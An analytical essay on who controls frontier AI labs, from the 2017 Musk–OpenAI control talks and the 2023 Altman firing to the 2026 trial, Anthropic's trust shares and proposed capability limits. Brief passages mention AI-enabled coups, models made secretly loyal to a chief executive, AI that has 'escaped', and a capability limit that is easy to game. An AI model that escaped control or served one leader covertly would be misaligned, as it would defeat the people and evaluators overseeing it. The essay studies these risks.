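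One side of a lawsuit chose many of these records. OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages as "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit", which was also part of its defence in court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* adds court exhibits that OpenAI left out, including notes to Musk from Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the company. The emails are more trustworthy than OpenAI's commentary on them or witnesses' memories nine years later, because the founders wrote them long before anyone sued.

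### Fear of DeepMind and the price of AGI

Musk wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In April he wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI because the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

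Musk cared less about whether OpenAI was a charity. In November 2015, shortly before the launch, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. OpenAI began as a nonprofit anyway, and Musk promised to cover whatever part of its announced $1 billion other donors didn't provide.

In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an estimate of what they would need. Going from 600 AI training chips to 5,000 would be fairly cheap, at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. But spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially after that, and Sutskever's only reassurance was that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

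Musk told Brockman the next day that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but might not be right any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

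Nobody owns a charity, but a company has shareholders, whose votes usually determine who can dismiss its head. The founders now had to decide who would hold those votes.

### What Musk asked for

Brockman later testified that a meeting that August began warmly (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Musk had recently given Teslas to some employees, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. When the others raised a division of shares that Musk didn't like, he said "I decline", picked up the painting and left, telling them he would withhold new funding until they had sorted matters out.

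According to Brockman, Musk said that his business experience entitled him to a majority of the shares and that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. Shares without votes would have funded the city just as well, so the Mars plan explains why Musk would want money but not why he would want control of AGI. However, Brockman also testified that Musk wanted full control and said he would decide when to give it up.

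Zilis recorded Brockman and Sutskever's position on 28 August, after talking with them over the weekend. They could accept Musk having "near full control" at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but wanted him to have less control if he gave it less time. They also hoped for some way to overrule him in extreme cases. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years.

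Musk answered Zilis seven minutes later. He called this "very annoying" and asked her to encourage them to go and start a company.

At some point in the talks, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters. That would have left roughly a quarter for Altman, the staff and everyone else. DW (2026) quoted Altman's testimony that Musk had earlier asked for 90%, a figure that "then softened, but it always was a majority". Messages between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September 2017 describe Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on a share of 50–60%. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive.

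Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Investors in the first funding round, mostly Musk, would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to 12 and probably 16 people.

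| Directors | Musk's appointees | Other founders | Everyone else | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

He called 25% influence his "min comfort level". He counted the other founders as allies, which gave them seven of 16 votes, and wrote that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". He was planning for a board that could outvote him, which someone determined to control OpenAI permanently would be unlikely to do.

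But the same email contained a rule that would have let Musk keep his majority. Adding or removing a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block the change. Once Musk had appointed his four directors, they could have kept the board at seven and held their majority. The other founders would have had the same veto, but using it to block new directors would only have preserved Musk's majority. Even on a board of 16, Musk's four could have vetoed any new director and protected one another from removal.

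Control would therefore "change quickly" only if Musk let it. The obvious way to guarantee that he would was a contract, but Altman testified that Musk was unwilling to sign anything to that effect, despite saying he wanted control only in the early days (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

A founder who really means to step back after three years gives up little by promising it in writing. Still, a fixed date might fall at a terrible moment for the company, and Musk had a reason for wanting control. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI recalls him saying that he had been burned by not having it in the past.

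On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI says the others came close to accepting Musk's terms.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman had also signed. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment the day before, when they realised they were hiding their biggest worries for fear of losing Musk and Altman. They admitted they had never thought seriously about what would happen if they succeeded, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic".

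They objected to Musk's terms mainly because he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI. They replied that the negotiation had shown how much absolute control mattered to him. For example, he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They feared that as AGI came closer he would keep control, whatever he intended at the time.

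Musk had apparently argued that they could always protect themselves by leaving. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". Forethought made a related argument eight years later in its report on AI-enabled coups, warning that leaders who can replace their staff with AI no longer need the staff's consent.

They then used Musk's own case for OpenAI to argue against his terms. Like Musk, they worried that Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". So it made no sense, they argued, to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, when they could design one that ruled this out. The argument doesn't depend on Musk being hungry for power, because nobody could be sure that even a very good person wouldn't change.

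They praised Altman as a counterbalance to Musk and said he had stood his ground on the long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore it. But they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

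Brockman and Sutskever also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't pushed on control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This admission makes their refusal more convincing, because they thought at the time that their financial interest lay in taking the shares and keeping quiet.

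Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and told them either to do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. He added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

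In his published reply, a single sentence, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure but answered none of the questions about him. Two days after the email, Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found them childish at times, and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

### Musk's exit and Brockman's diary

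Musk still wanted more say in the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's 2026 account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues if they left. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted these terms.

Brockman's diary entry for 6 November 2017 became some of Musk's best evidence. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". He wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

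Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof that the others had secretly planned to take the charity from him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why accepting Musk's demand for a commitment would be dishonest, and that nobody deceived Musk because nobody accepted the demand. The company concedes that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board. It cites a line in the same entry about Sutskever feeling that they morally shouldn't, and says they kept trying to work with Musk.

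The diary also shows that in one conversation, Musk sounded more like a disappointed donor than someone who couldn't bear to share authority. According to Brockman's notes, Musk doubted that they could raise the money but told them to go ahead, and offered to give new donors "any fancy title" and diminish his own. He complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70% of the cash.

By the end of January 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that this was the only path that could hope to match Google, but they didn't want to work at Tesla. He also warned that he would either become much more involved or cut his role to almost nothing, because he wouldn't accept a position where people thought he had more influence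 than he did. He left the board in February.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit and with a cap on investors' returns. This looks rather like the conversion without Musk that Brockman had condemned. OpenAI replies that Musk had already quit, had encouraged the others to raise billions, and saw the announcement in advance. He asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new arm.

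OpenAI says it offered Musk shares several times and he declined. His refusal of shares that came without control suggests that he wasn't mainly after money, but he may also have declined because he expected the company to fail. In December 2018 he had put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically.

### What the witnesses said in 2026

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit conversion undone, and up to $134 billion in damages, which he said should go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The witnesses therefore had much to gain or lose from how the jury saw these old negotiations.

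Altman testified on 12 May that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's push for control. He said the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to the Associated Press's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. As Altman remembered it, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, but perhaps control should pass to his children.

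Even if Altman remembered this accurately, an offhand answer to an unexpected question is weak evidence that Musk planned to found a dynasty. It does suggest that he hadn't worked out how his control would end, which Brockman and Sutskever had wanted in writing.

According to Quartz, Altman gave two explanations for Musk's behaviour. He said that Musk generally didn't trust other people with important decisions, and that Musk had made it a rule to involve himself only in ventures he controlled. Neither explanation requires that Musk wanted to rule anybody. Someone who thinks other people will make bad decisions may be overconfident, or may have been right often enough to think so. Both explanations come from a rival whom Musk was suing at the time.

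Altman had another reason to doubt that Musk would step back. He said that in his experience with start-ups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). If that is true, it is as much a reason to worry about Altman as about Musk. Noam Wasserman's figures suggest that most founders lose the top job, but Musk's terms would have allowed him to refuse to leave.

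Brockman's testimony agreed with Altman's on the main point. Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) reported that he said Musk rejected proposals to limit his authority. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run a competitor, told the jury that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Sutskever had helped to remove Altman briefly in 2023, so he had less reason than the other two to protect him, but he still held a stake in OpenAI worth an estimated $7 billion.

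Musk said that he had paid for most of OpenAI and that any shares should reflect this. He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the 2017 talks. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying that he gave them "$38 million of essentially free funding", from which they built an $800 billion company. His 2017 board email, in which he wrote that his initial control would soon change, partly supports his claim that his majority would have shrunk quickly.

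Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Brockman about money. In August 2017, during the talks over shares, Brockman had written in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" By the time of the trial, his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Molo used the diary to suggest that Brockman and Altman had been looking for a way out of the nonprofit while assuring Musk that they were committed to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk's case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026) called the notes the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. They are also among the most believable, because people seldom invent private notes that make them look greedy.

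Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, but said he was an honest businessperson and had not tried to deceive OpenAI's board.

### A verdict about the calendar

The jury found against Musk on 18 May. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations, the legal time limit for suing. They therefore did not decide whether Altman's account of Musk's demands or Musk's account of being cheated was true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict, citing substantial evidence for it.

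Musk said the only open question was when the theft took place, and he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying the decision set a precedent "to loot charities". 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (26 November 2026), a Chinese report on the two sides' next trial, still described the May verdict as a defeat for Musk and mentioned no ruling on an appeal.

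That next trial, due in Texas in March 2027, is about competition rather than charity. Two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026.

### Did the more power-seeking founder win?

Musk pushed hardest for control of OpenAI and did not get it. He was its main donor, and Brockman and Sutskever believed they were most likely to succeed with him. They wanted him so much that they offered to give up their shares and make themselves "easily firable". But they refused to give him sole control, and they kept the company despite having far less money and fame than he did. At least at the control stage, this counts against a simple version of the selection argument, in which AI companies go to whoever pushes hardest for control.

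After the refusal, OpenAI still ended up under Altman, whose motives they had also questioned in the same email. Brockman testified that Musk and Altman were the only candidates to lead the new company. The people who had offered to be easy to dismiss weren't competing for the top job, as the selection argument predicts.

People can resist a colleague's ambition only if they can see it. Musk asked openly for a majority, a title and four board seats, so the others knew what they were refusing. Altman gave them nothing as definite to refuse. According to Brockman's notes, Altman told them in November 2017 that his own views on structure mattered much less to him than making the two of them "fully happy". That may have been generosity, good politics or both, but it was certainly a better way to keep scarce researchers than walking out, as Musk had done.

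Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 possible leaders want lasting control, and that 25 of those 50 ask for it openly. If colleagues reject the 25 who ask, the share who want lasting control falls only from 50% to 33% (25 of the remaining 75). If the rejected candidates then start their own companies, as Musk eventually did, the share among all heads of companies returns to 50%.

There is no proof that Altman belongs with the 25. He told the jury that his only stake in OpenAI was an indirect one through Y Combinator. Someone seeking permanent control would normally want voting shares, because a chief executive without them depends on the board.

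### Confidence, fear and the need for money

The emails show a lot of overconfidence, as the optimism account predicts. In July 2017 Sutskever expected OpenAI to "completely solve" adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool an AI) by the end of August, and thought robotics should be completely solved within three years. Neither happened. His estimate that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware also looks low beside the $50 billion that Brockman said OpenAI would spend on computing in 2026 alone. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad outline, within three years.

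Musk was just as confident in the opposite direction when he gave OpenAI no chance against Google. Overconfidence may explain why all of these people thought they should be building AGI, but it explains the fight less well. Musk's opponents took the dangers of AGI seriously, and they refused him because they worried about who would own it.

That refusal is some of the best evidence for the founders' own account that they entered the race to stop someone worse. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk they feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, and they held Musk, their biggest donor, to the same standard even though it might have cost them his money. Brockman estimated in his diary that they would need at most $150 million for 2018, about four times what Musk gave OpenAI in total. Few founders risk so much funding for a principle, though the decision later made both of them billionaires.

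Musk's behaviour is harder to interpret. A sincere steward who feared DeepMind would want strong control over OpenAI, especially if he trusted his own judgement more than anyone else's. But a steward who wanted no single person to control AGI should have welcomed the ironclad agreement that Zilis described to him. Musk's irritation at it, and his reported refusal to sign a limit, fit a desire for lasting control better. However, the strongest evidence that he refused comes from the people he was suing.

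Competition explains the change in OpenAI's structure better than any founder's character. All four disliked the thought of Google winning, and at some point each supported a for-profit arm to keep up with it. Six months after Altman declared his enthusiasm for the nonprofit, Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for large companies with returns capped at 50 times their money. OpenAI would have needed outside money under Musk too.

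Competition did not decide who would be in charge. A different answer from Brockman and Sutskever in September 2017 would have made Musk chief executive, and Google's lead would have been the same either way. But the pressure to compete affected even the people who had refused him. In a January 2018 email, Brockman wrote that they were "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. In the same email he called for custom AI chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020.

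## Who kept control later, and what limits they accepted

Brockman and Sutskever could refuse to give Musk control of AGI in 2017 because he didn't have that control yet. Removing someone who already runs the company is harder. If boards, staff and investors can remove a leader they distrust, a race that attracts power-seekers may still not end with one in charge. OpenAI's board tried to remove its CEO in November 2023.

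### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

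The board had the formal power to do this without anyone else's approval, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and investors had no vote. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, was told only just before the public was.

But Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

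Altman says he was ready to accept the dismissal until other people fought it. An April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describes a more active response. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house. He recalls telling people there to relax because whatever happened would happen, but he also said his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

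Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI's board had asked Amodei to replace Altman and merge the company with Anthropic, and that he declined. Someone who wanted control of AGI above all else might have accepted. But most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave, so there might have been little left to control.

### What the directors had read

Before the vote, Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that Sutskever feared Altman enough to send them as disappearing messages. Farrow and Marantz also described notes that Amodei made at OpenAI. The two sets of documents contain allegations that Altman offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream, and misled colleagues about safety requirements.

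Farrow and Marantz found many small alleged deceptions in the two sets of documents, but no "smoking gun" in either. Sutskever concluded that such conduct was no way to build safe AGI. Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Some directors thought the documents proved that Altman could not be trusted with humanity's future, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026).

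The directors had their own complaints about what Altman didn't tell them. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. McCauley heard from an employee that Microsoft had let people in India use an early version of ChatGPT before a mandatory safety check was finished. Altman had not mentioned this during many hours of briefing the board.

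Altman replied in 2024 that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection, and he later testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. The New Yorker reports that when the directors pressed him about deception in a call after his dismissal, he said, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he doesn't remember that.

Most of this concerns honesty rather than a desire for power. One board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had a strong desire to please people and little concern about the consequences of deceiving them. Someone who wants to please everyone could make contradictory promises without any plan to gain control. But Farrow and Marantz wrote that most of the people they interviewed saw in Altman "a relentless will to power". That same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want all the power over AGI.

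Amodei and Sutskever now run competitors to OpenAI, which gives them a motive to think badly of Altman. But they wrote the documents while they still worked at OpenAI, and Farrow and Marantz say the two were never close, so their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they had been friends.

### The outside review

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024, the company published a summary of the findings and put Altman back on the board. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

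The firm produced no written report for the public. Farrow and Marantz allege that the investigation was narrow, and many current and former employees told them they were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Some directors said continuing questions about the integrity of the firm's findings could lead to another investigation. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received a spoken briefing, but a person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie".

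Even a perfect review of this kind would have shown only whether the executive had done anything that required dismissal. That is a fairly low standard, and an executive could meet it and still be a poor choice to control AGI. The directors who commissioned the review also owed their seats to the settlement that had brought him back.

### Why the dismissal failed

Altman held no voting shares. He won because OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, and the staff wanted him.

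OpenAI's employees had several reasons to support Sam Altman after the board fired him. Many of them presumably admired him. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. They also had to choose between a leader they knew and accusations the board wouldn't explain. For the same reasons, they could have supported a leader with no desire for power.

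Staff had once used the same leverage to restrain OpenAI's executives. In the company's early years, according to The New Yorker, executives discussed a "countries plan" to make national governments compete to fund the company. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser, said Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of provoking a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan.

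A threat by 700 employees to leave would matter much less once AI did most of the research, whether they supported or opposed the chief executive.

Failed dismissals can also make selection worse. Suppose 100 company heads want lasting power and 100 don't. Boards distrust 60 of the power-seekers and 20 of the others, and try to dismiss all 80.

| How often a dismissal succeeds | Power-seekers left | Others left | Power-seekers' share |
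|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| One time in four | 85 | 95 | 47% |
| One in ten against power-seekers, three in four against others | 94 | 85 | 53% |

In the last row, the boards are three times as likely to distrust a power-seeker as to distrust anyone else. Power-seekers still end up with a bigger share of the posts than they started with, because most of the people the boards manage to remove are those who don't fight back. One failed dismissal shows that a board may be unable to remove someone it has the legal power to dismiss, but it can't show which row is closest to the truth.

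Before he became chief executive, Altman also privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them asked him to. Altman disputes that this was a secret deal for the title, and Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic". According to The New Yorker, the board was alarmed when it found out, because Altman had in effect appointed his own board. The promise had no effect in 2023, when Sutskever wanted Altman out but Brockman didn't.

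### People who left instead

Leaving an AI company is usually easier than removing its leader. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and the passages from Amodei's notes give more detail on why they left.

In the merge-and-assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Keeping the clause was at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

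According to Amodei, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman doesn't remember this. Months later, according to the notes, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis left in 2020.

Following the clause would have meant giving up the race, so it was much stronger evidence of good intentions than most promises in this field. But nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz suggest this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing, but the company continued.

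More people left after the failed dismissal. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, resigned in May 2024. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but four people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Researchers believed OpenAI kept the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike, who went to Anthropic, called the 20% promise "a pretty effective retention tool". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and started her own AI company.

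Each departure made another revolt less likely, because the people who distrusted Altman most were no longer there to join one. It also added competitors to the race. If the selection argument is right, departures are a bad way to settle disputes, because they leave the distrusted leader with a more loyal company.

### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind's founders gave up control in 2014 when they sold the company to Google, then spent years trying to get some of it back. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks about a separate legal structure for DeepMind, which the founders had sought on the grounds that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful AI.

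Independence would have limited Google but also made Hassabis more powerful, so the attempt is weak evidence of his motives. His decision to stay for another five years as head of a division whose owner could replace him is better evidence. Many people would have stayed for the computing power, but someone who couldn't tolerate being subordinate would probably have left, as Musk did in 2018.

Musk set up xAI so that he would never have to negotiate for control. It began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025. In 2026 it merged into SpaceX, where Musk holds 84% of the votes. In 2017 he had told OpenAI's other founders that his minimum was 25% influence over the board. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Musk controlled SpaceX long before it had anything to do with AGI. He has said that he was once burned by not having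 control, which gives him a reason to keep it, and nothing in the arrangement suggests that he plans to give it up.

### Who can dismiss them now

| Head in December 2026 | Who can dismiss them | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Very little |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The company's board | Overlapping boards, and a repeat of 2023 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The board, most of which a trust elects | Founders and employees can together overrule the trust |
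| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | The company's board | Unknown, as its voting terms aren't public |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | SpaceX's board | Musk's 84% of the votes |

Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, is by far the easiest to remove. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold about half of Alphabet's votes. They and Alphabet's chief executive would probably have more control over AGI built at Google than Kavukcuoglu would.

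OpenAI became a more ordinary company in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and owned 26% of it in April 2026. But all except one of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the board made a bad decision about Altman, the Foundation directors who could correct it would be nearly the same people.

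### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the arrangement, says the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon. They wanted people with no financial interest in the company to choose most of its board.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to any profit:

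- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one. It lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the other. It carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors.

Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%, which means that they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree.

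The seven founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Figures in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that together they own about a tenth of the company. After giving those shares away, they would own about 2% but would still have 50.1% of the vote.

The pledge is hard to explain if AI leaders are after money, but it is almost no evidence of whether they want power. Someone who cared only about power could make the same pledge without losing anything they valued, and a steward who distrusted outside shareholders would want the same terms.

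However, no single founder controls the 50.1%, whereas Musk has no comparable partners sharing control of his votes. If most of the seven founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. If "most" means four, Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the other five to agree with them. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining in their company.

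The trust is a weaker check than it looks because of who can change it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The filing has since set out the terms, and Mowshowitz reads them as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

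OpenAI's employees had to threaten to destroy the company to get their way. If directors chosen by Anthropic's trust dismissed Amodei and his staff reacted in the same way, the founders and employees could, on Mowshowitz's reading, defeat the trustees with a vote. That would make the trust weaker against a popular leader than its power to choose most of the board suggests, though it would still be a serious obstacle to a leader who had lost colleagues' support.

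The trustees are Clinton Health Access Initiative head Neil Shah, national security specialist Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them depends on Amodei for a career. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Good governance may matter more for checking a leader's power. The fifth seat is empty, so for now the trustees could split two against two.

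### Offers to slow down

Besides letting others dismiss them, leaders can limit their power over AGI by agreeing not to build it too fast. Altman and Brockman made such an offer on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

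They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI had left a similar gap in 2023, when it called for strong public oversight in *Governance of superintelligence* but admitted that it did not yet know how to design such oversight.

For a measure, they suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text:

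perplexity = *e*^loss, where loss is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among eight equally likely words (strictly, pieces of words). Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores and suggested that each company promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

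Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The score describes a model after it has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it practises tasks such as writing code. A company that had reached the limit could put all its spare computing power into reinforcement learning, and its models would keep getting more capable without any change in its score.

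A power-seeker could happily accept a limit that was easy to game. One that was hard to game would be less welcome, and it would restrict the leading company most, because the companies behind could keep going until they caught up. Altman and Brockman's offer might therefore be a major concession or almost none, depending on the number they left out.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a competitive setback for the sake of caution. Altman and Brockman say that pausing the training and testing of its best models in September came "at a real competitive cost". A pause is stronger evidence than a promise, but the size of the setback is their own estimate, and a power-seeker would also pause to deal with AI that had escaped.

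Amodei has asked for legislation based on five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. This is a more serious offer than a voluntary limit because a founder can't revoke a law, although the law would burden rivals too.

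### Letting outsiders look

Willingness to admit outside evaluators probably separates stewards from power-seekers better than any of these offers. Evaluators who can see how a company trains and uses its models take some of an honest leader's time and reduce confidentiality, but they could ruin a plan to make the models secretly loyal to the chief executive.

Anthropic has taken some steps towards outside scrutiny. In September, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the company says it plans to admit several organisations. It also published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Publishing these figures regularly would make a large private project harder to hide, and would show how fast the company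 was ceasing to need the staff who might object to one.

The evaluators' first months also showed a weakness. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

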